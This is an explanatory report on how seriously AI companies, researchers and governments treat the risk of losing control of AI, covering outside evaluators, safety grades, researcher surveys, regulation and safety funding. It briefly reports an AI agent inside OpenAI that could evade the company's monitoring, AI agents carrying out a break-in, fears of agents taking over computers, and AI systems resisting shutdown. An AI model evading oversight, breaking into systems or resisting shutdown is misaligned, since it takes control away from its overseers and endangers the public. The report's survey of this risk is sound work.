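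Others doubt that METR can be a check on anyone. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties might disqualify a financial auditor. METR is more careful about money. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

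METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to the AI companies. In October it reported that an AI agent inside OpenAI could avoid the company's monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development considerably, which NPR says alarmed many in the field. Gyges is still right about authority, because METR can tell the public about a danger but can't make a company stop.

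Letting in critics with a record of publishing bad news is fairly good evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, because a company that only wanted to look safe would not choose them. Anthropic's version is better evidence than OpenAI's. But both companies had also promised outside evaluation in a White House accord, so by November the decision was no longer purely voluntary.

### How do outside experts grade the companies?

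The AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. Each expert gave a letter grade for every area, with brief reasons. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the new assessors.

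The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first overall with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. In existential safety, the weakest area, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the three Chinese companies all failed. The institute says in its summary that no company exceeds a C- in this area, though the highest grade was a D+. The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D in the previous edition, so the top grade has risen slightly, but with a panel of seven the change could easily be noise.

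Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. One is Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2014 article on neglect with Max Tegmark, now the institute's chair. Another is David Krueger, who started the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Mistral also objects that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models, even though their customers can then add their own safety controls.

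The low marks partly reflect how hard the graders think the problem is. They credited efforts such as Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged them all "entirely inadequate". They also objected that methods for spotting bad behaviour do not prevent it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a company could devote half its budget to the problem and still get a D, though an expert who thought control would be fairly easy might give the same company an A.

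The marks are therefore more useful for comparing companies. Anthropic and xAI face the same unsolved problem and the same graders, so their marks differ largely because of what each company has chosen to do. Someone who trusts only the comparison would still conclude that a few companies make a real effort and most make very little.

### More than 10%, and no plan

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the argument to a far larger audience. His posts drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, which made the posts harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence and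 put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

Like Hubinger, other senior people have warned about the risk. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Christiano wrote when he joined OpenAI's board that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

Some readers saw all this as advertising. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, points out that within days of Coxon's posts, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models and Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that all of this happened shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Trent writes of the company's talk of existential risk, "It is the product," and suspects that a slowdown would protect companies that are already ahead.

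Anthropic's call for a slowdown is weak evidence that it takes the risk seriously, because a slowdown might well help the leading companies. But the simplest explanation of what Hubinger wrote is that he and his colleagues believe it. Marketing is a poor explanation, because while telling investors that a product is powerful may raise its price, telling them that its makers don't know how to control its successors invites regulation and lawsuits. Coxon gave the same account of his former colleagues' beliefs even while attacking the company.

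But sincerity makes the companies' position harder to defend. The comparison with doctors who have no cure fails here, because the companies are building the source of the risk. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and still helps to build it, either has an unusually good reason or has not let the belief affect the decision.

### The argument for building it anyway

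Amodei (2026) gives the companies' reason most fully in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He starts from the premise that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. He argues that its danger depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company can invent better methods for others to copy and show that caution is compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the careful company is in the lead.

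He says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the policy.

The argument that a careful company should join the race to make it safer can justify building something that the company believes might kill everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of extinction is 15% if the company stays out and 12% if it joins and improves everyone's habits. Then joining is right, even though a 12% chance is terrible. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry and the chance rises to 18%, joining is a disaster. No one can measure these probabilities, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars has an obvious interest in believing that joining lowers the risk.

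Amodei concedes part of the second possibility, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and is drawing its rivals into both. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how safe the best practices are. Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

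Another weakness is that any developer can use the same argument. If two companies each believe that only they will act responsibly, as Coxon says Anthropic's staff do, both will race while sincerely thinking they are reducing the risk. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

The promises to admit outside evaluators are a small test of the theory, and the result supports both sides. Anthropic made the promise first and OpenAI matched it within hours, as Amodei would predict, but two months later OpenAI delivered a weaker version. Cooperation may also be spreading in other ways. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans for a joint body to set safety standards. The body could start work by early 2027, though without government oversight.

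Amodei rejects halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology could cure diseases, and that it can be built safely. But he now wants a slower pace. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones provide plenty of useful evidence. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

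### What have the companies given up?

The best example of a sacrifice is Anthropic's recent decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

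Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less impressive relative to the danger, since he had written in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Still, Anthropic chose to make a real sacrifice while its competitors carried on, and few other decisions by any AI company are such clear examples of that.

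OpenAI also held back some training. In an August 2026 newsletter, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it improved monitoring and security. Smaller runs, other research and all its products continued, and the newsletter also announced that advertising in ChatGPT would expand into 31 more European markets. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) links the hold to a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's own safety rules, and reports that some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks. If so, the rules worked roughly as intended, though they hurt the company's reputation with customers.

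Some apparent sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern about extinction. Voss reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons, a decision that a federal judge ruled unlawful in August. The refusal suggests that Anthropic will sometimes lose business for a principle, but the principle had little to do with losing control of AI. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June because the American government had asked it to, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

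Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or a good part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests, and that outsiders often can't tell when it had no choice.

But the companies have also generally retreated from their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Russell says that companies once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, but now plan to release them "even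 if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

The companies have made their pledges to pause conditional on what their rivals do, which removes most of the pledges' value. They argue that if one developer stops and the others don't, the world may get the same dangerous system a few months later from someone less careful. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and rivals were always likely to be close behind at that point.

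In some ways the delays of 2026 are better evidence than the old pledges, because the companies carried them out. But the companies also chose when the delays would start and how long they would last. The index's reviewers want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule its safety advisers, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could block a release against its executives' wishes. Amodei writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The reviewers have asked Anthropic to replace its descriptive danger levels with numerical ones. Until it does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached that point.

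## How seriously do AI researchers and governments take it?

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, more than half of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. When another team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. Governments now fund institutes that test advanced models, and several leaders spoke about losing control of AI in 2026. But the laws in force mostly require companies to write safety plans and report accidents.

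### What have researchers signed?

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

More than 100 professors of AI signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were among them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, three of the biggest donors to AI safety. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman signed three years before he left mathematics to work on AI safety.

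The list of signatories shows that it isn't only cranks who worry about extinction. But people with very different views could agree to such a short sentence, since it contains no probability or call for action. Sceptics pointed out that some signatories were still funding or building the technology.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a more specific statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

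### What do the surveys find?

Signatures show how many people are worried enough to sign, but a survey can also show how many disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI journals or conferences. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

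| Cause of the extinction or loss of power | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could wipe people out, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group that answered the question about control gave the higher median. The groups contained different people, so no individual was inconsistent, but many of them probably didn't have a settled number in mind. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending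 on how the researchers asked.

Some critics object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

The survey may also overrepresent people who fear AI, since only 15% of those contacted responded. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, defends it fairly well against this worry in its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and the group paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

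That last result makes it unlikely that the 5% came from people deeply worried about AI, but it also makes the figure less impressive. Someone who can barely remember thinking about a question may answer "5%" only to mean that they can't rule it out.

The survey is now out of date. Its respondents expected that AI would need 19 years to be able to research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning. By July 2026, according to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

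For a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves concern.

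Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool its users could always switch off and another that expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for why a system with almost any goal might resist a shutdown. Field suggests that better explanations might change minds. But it could also be that people who are already worried read more about the subject than people who find it implausible.

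The largest survey seems to contradict all this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the replies into 51 categories. *Nature* also reported the results.

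Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the replies, ranking sixteenth, behind concerns including malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary of the findings, called this a corrective to media hype about extinction.

The 3.4% figure slightly understates the concern, because some replies categorized under "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) describe the same fear in other words. Adding all three categories gives at most 8.4%, about the same share as those who worry most about misinformation. But combining categories also raises the totals for other concerns, and nearly a quarter of replies were about people misusing AI or relying on it too much.

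The low response rate is a bigger problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report it as 7.6%, which matches the share of invitees who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. The team offered no payment and acknowledges that people who chose to answer may not be typical.

### How can a 5% risk not be the main worry?

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. A homeowner might pay for insurance against a small chance of a serious fire, but probably worries more about damp that is already there, gets worse each winter and needs fixing. In the same way, a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about the fake videos already circulating.

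In the 2023 survey, too, more than half of those asked called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey defined that research broadly, including work on making algorithms easier to understand and on spreading AI's benefits, so the support wasn't only for research on extinction.

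Still, a 5% chance of extinction means over 400 million expected deaths, by the arithmetic Gowers used. It would be strange for someone who firmly believed that to worry more about hype. Many researchers probably say 5% because they are uncertain, and don't choose their work based on it. People who specialise in these risks give much higher numbers. At a gathering of leaders and thinkers on existential risk in February 2026, the 59 attendees who shared their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

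All three surveys of researchers predate the events of 2026, and there are signs that opinion has moved. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive progress. However, 25 people are too few to represent the field, and Krueger had started the 2023 statement.

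In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ too much to measure the change, but it is fairly clear that support for slowing down has grown.

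### What do governments pay for?

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines advanced AI models. Their headline budgets don't separate loss of control from other risks, so each body's choice of projects is the best guide to how much of its budget goes to loss of control. The money and staff figures in the table are from 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Money | Staff | Place of loss of control in its work |
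|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | A major research area, with a £15 million fund for alignment |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | No figure | Minor; it has concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 125 | One of several units works on AI safety |

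The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its research on alignment, so the change hurt AI ethics more than work on extinction risk.

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a mission centred on national security and competitiveness.

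These sums are small next to private money. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, which is led by the British institute's former chief scientist, is well above the institute's annual budget. But the institute can do things that charities can't, such as testing models using classified knowledge of weapons.

The renamings fit a wider change. Existential risk featured at the international summits of 2023 and 2024, but as Brookings notes, policymakers moved away from it at the 2025 summit in Paris. Security officials tend to think first about enemies. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security experts between April and July 2026. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country.

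Some of those experts doubted that officials could judge the other threats anyway. They complain in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that senior officials lack technical knowledge and depend on the companies to tell them what AI can do. Such a government would struggle to tell whether a company's warning about extinction was honest or a sales pitch.

### What have governments made anyone do?

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. An official code of practice, which many of them have signed, lists loss of control as one of four dangers they must examine. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model.

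Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Microsoft added loss of control to its list of tracked risks partly because of these laws. But the laws leave companies to write most of their own safety rules. None of them sets a maximum acceptable risk of losing control or requires a company to show that it could control a more capable model before training it.

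The US government relies on both requests and pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreign countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

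This is the clearest case of a government stopping a leading company from offering a finished model. It shows that the United States can act quickly when it wants to. But companies can't plan around unwritten rules, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are checking models for signs of lost control or only for the ability to help with cyber attacks. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

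In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a stronger proposal, not yet enacted, to ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. The polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the idea, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

CFR, the American foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts outside government and found that most think AI governance is failing.

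### What changed in 2026?

On 14 September, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The task force also asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Within about a month of the president's remark, his own officials were studying part of what he had dismissed.

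Trump may have changed his mind a little, or he may be responding to voters. In a poll published four days after the announcement, about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His position on rules has changed less than his tone. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

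The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in a speech on 30 November, calling on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, so his speech puts no new duty on companies for now.

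### Money in the midterms

Politicians also had a new financial reason to pay attention. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates. By mid-October 2026, the group had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations for a quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff.

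Groups that favour safety rules were meanwhile raising more money. Hashim and Irwin report that one, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long promoted AI safety laws. The industry's super PAC even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act".

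The two journalists aren't entirely detached, since they say their newsletter's reporting helped to provoke the protests at OpenAI. But their point about Leading the Future's money is easy to check against official filings. The effect of the spending is less clear. According to the same newsletter's assessment after the election, pro-safety groups had done well but AI had decided few races. Candidates who back AI safety may also care mainly about children's use of chatbots or about jobs, so spending on safety rules isn't always aimed at preventing extinction.

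### Is political will now the scarce thing?

Some safety advocates think the field has enough ideas but governments lack the will to use them. The head of one think tank argued this at length in mid-2026 and acknowledged a conflict of interest at the start, since the think tank does the kind of advocacy that would get more money if funders agreed.

The advocate's best evidence is how little companies use of what they already know about managing risk. SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found at any of the companies would score 59%. Competition discourages companies from doing this voluntarily, so the advocate thinks governments will have to require it.

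The advocate also argues that few politicians have had a proper conversation about the danger. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with general intelligence. Safety groups are partly to blame. Around ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, named no specific risks in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading.

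Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it is, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and he has since said he expects a smaller reduction.

Critics of this argument include the policy writer Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty laws would lock in bad rules, and doubts that the US government would use new powers well. Whether his objection is persuasive depends mostly on the size of the danger, because someone who expects an AI takeover will accept a clumsy law more readily than someone who doesn't. The researcher Richard Ngo warns that raising the alarm without a clear proposal can make things worse, for instance by inspiring people to found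 new AI companies.

Advocacy may also matter less than events. The think tank's head concedes that the release of one Anthropic model, Mythos, perhaps did more to alert politicians to cyber risks than all the campaign groups combined. Since then, a break-in by AI agents and a resignation at Anthropic have brought loss of control over AI into the news, and these events may also have had more effect than the campaigns.

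The most important objection is that governments need research as well as political will. The best practices in SaferAI's ratings would make today's models safer, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so no government can order companies to do it. A government could order them to stop, as MIRI wants, but countries would want to know that their rivals had stopped too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say the world still lacks the technical tools to slow AI development across the field, and even a very determined government can't use those tools until someone invents them.

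## Can a problem with this much money behind it still be neglected?

Philanthropists may commit about $1.45 billion to AI safety in 2026, around five times a rough estimate of the field's funding in 2022. An extra dollar probably does less good now than it did in 2022, but the total could still be much too small. Economists who have estimated how much a rich country should spend on the problem get sums hundreds of times larger, though only by assuming that the spending would reduce the risk.

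People usually call a problem neglected when it gets less effort than it deserves. In the theory of how to choose between causes, "neglectedness" means only how few resources a problem already receives. Perpetual motion machines are very neglected in this second sense, since hardly anyone funds them, but it is reasonable not to fund them. Cancer research is much less neglected and may still deserve more money. When the forum commenter fergusq answered a warning about AI by pointing to "massive funds" for safety research, that was evidence of low neglectedness in the second sense, but it didn't show whether the funding was enough.

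Some people who compare causes would rather say "uncrowded", because "neglected" already implies that someone is making a mistake.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth I, measured in lives saved or any other unit. Let R be the money the problem already receives, and p(R) the share of the problem that this money solves. The good done so far is I × p(R), so the next dollar is worth

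I × dp/dR

where dp/dR is the extra share of the problem that one more dollar would solve.

Hardly anyone can guess that number directly for something like alignment. It is easier to imagine the field growing by a tenth, or doubling. Multiplying dp/dR by R and then dividing by R changes nothing, but it splits the expression into parts that people can think about separately:

I × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

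I is the problem's importance. The middle part is its tractability, or how much of the problem a given percentage increase in funding would solve. 1/R is its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by multiplying the same three factors, though it calls the first two scale and solvability.

Suppose a disease will kill a million people, and the world spends $10 million on it. If 10% more money would save 1% of those people, tractability is 0.1. The next dollar then saves 1,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01 lives, or one life for every $100. If the world already spent $100 million, and the death toll and tractability stayed the same, saving a life would cost $1,000.

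To assume that tractability stays the same as funding grows is to assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money solves the same additional share of the problem. Doubling the funding would then halve the value of the next dollar. AI safety had roughly $0.3 billion in 2022, and the main funders' hopes for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, so a dollar would do about a sixth as much good now as it did then.

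With the more cautious total of $1.45 billion, the next dollar would do about a fifth as much as it did in 2022. But the 2022 estimate included some $50 million that AI companies spent on their own safety work, and the 2026 totals leave out such spending. Anthropic's safety computing alone may be worth $1.2 billion a year. If that were added to the $1.45 billion, the next dollar would do about a ninth as much as in 2022.

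The next dollar could still be worth as much as in 2022 if the stakes or the chances of success had risen enough to offset the growth in spending. On the sixfold figure, someone who put the risk at 2% then and puts it at 12% now would see no decline. Research may also have become easier because there are more capable models to study, as Dario Amodei argues. But a five-year research project is worth little if superintelligence arrives in two. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, but it would take a lot to offset a ninefold increase in spending.

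Expected funding also affects how neglected a problem is. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" as AI fortunes reach charities, and asks how much money the field could use well. If large donations arrive in 2028, work that can wait until then is less neglected than it looks today, but the donations won't help work that has to happen sooner.

### How much more than pandemics?

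The formula can also compare two problems. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does equal good in both when their budgets are proportional to their importance multiplied by their tractability.

In a 2023 online discussion, one participant compared AI safety with preventing engineered pandemics. The participant reasoned that if the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics, and AI safety scores ten times as high on importance and tractability combined, then AI safety should receive $10 billion a year before the next dollar does equal good in either field. If it scores a hundred times as high, the figure is $100 billion.

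At $1.45 billion, and with the score of ten, the next dollar for AI safety would still do about seven times as much good as the next dollar for pandemic prevention. But someone who thinks the two problems are equally important and tractable should already prefer to fund pandemic prevention. The argument for more AI safety funding therefore depends on how large one judges the danger to be, which is an input to the formula.

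The answer also depends on the pandemic budget. 80,000 Hours cites biosecurity expert Greg Lewis's estimate that relevant spending is between $1 billion and $10 billion. With the higher figure and the same score of ten, AI safety would need $100 billion to draw level. Some of the same donors are also increasing pandemic funding.

### What the critics say

People who broadly share the formula's purpose have often criticized it. Some say it is redundant, because the R in tractability cancels the R in neglectedness. Anyone who knows all three factors already knows what the next dollar is worth and could have estimated that directly. Defenders reply that the separate factors are easier to judge. I agree that a guess about doubling the alignment field is easier to believe than a guess about what $1,000 would buy, but the result then depends mostly on the guess about doubling.

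Low funding can also be a sign that donors looked at a problem and decided it was hopeless. The formula allows for this through tractability, but people who use it loosely tend to treat a small budget as a point in a cause's favour. This possibility matters for AI because MIRI, among others, doubts that anyone can solve alignment in time. If MIRI is right, a small budget for alignment research may not be much of a mistake, and the neglected work is whatever would bring about a halt to AI development.

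Neglectedness is also hard to judge because it depends on how broadly a problem is defined. Helping one poor person whom no charity has reached would score infinitely well on neglectedness, even if helping their neighbour did just as much good. In a broad category, a large total can hide gaps. Over a thousand people work on AI safety, but 80,000 Hours thinks that only tens of people focus on how someone might use AI to seize power, and only a handful on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious.

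Returns may not diminish smoothly either. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody, and critics suggest that alignment could be similar, with almost all the benefit arriving at the end. The last dollar would then matter as much as the first. But nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and because of that uncertainty, even an all-or-nothing problem can have logarithmic returns on average. Suppose the total cost of a solution lies somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold steps between them. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys a one-in-three chance of success, and raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion adds another one-in-three chance for ten times as much money.

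Returns can also rise for a while, for example when early research shows later researchers where to look. A crowded field can still have good opportunities that everyone has missed. One critic counted four charities on a list of 76 British animal charities that seemed to focus on factory farming, which affects far more animals than the problems most of the others work on.

Finally, R includes staff as well as money. One proposed measure of a field's effective resources is the square root of its funding times the square root of its staff. If AI safety's funding has grown sixfold since 2022 and its staff about fourfold, its effective resources have grown a little less than fivefold. A donor and a job-seeker should also draw different conclusions, since a field with more money than people to spend it needs the job-seeker more.

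### Compared with what?

Figures for other problems give some sense of scale. The AI investment figure comes from Stanford HAI, and 80,000 Hours collected the climate change and pandemic figures from other sources.

| Area | What the figure covers | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Philanthropy | A little over $0.5 billion in 2025; about $1.45 billion in 2026 |
| AI development and products | Private investment in the United States | $285.9 billion in 2025 |
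| Climate change | Philanthropy | $6–10 billion |
| Climate change | All finance | About $1.6 trillion |
| Pandemics | Philanthropy | $1 billion |
| Pandemics | Prevention of worst cases | Probably under $10 billion |
| Pandemics | All prevention and response | About $130 billion |

AI safety is no longer an obscure cause among philanthropists. It now gets between a seventh and a quarter as much of their money as climate change does, and probably more than pandemics do.

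The gap is much wider if we count what governments and businesses spend on climate change. Total climate finance is about 1,100 times what philanthropists give to AI safety. The comparison is partly unfair because climate finance includes investments that earn money for their owners, such as solar farms, while the AI safety figure leaves out spending by companies and governments. Cutting emissions also requires replacing power stations and vehicles worldwide, whereas alignment research mostly needs researchers and computers. Still, the comparison shows how much more money a cause can attract when it doesn't rely on charity. Whole industries profit from reducing climate change, and AI safety has nothing on that scale.

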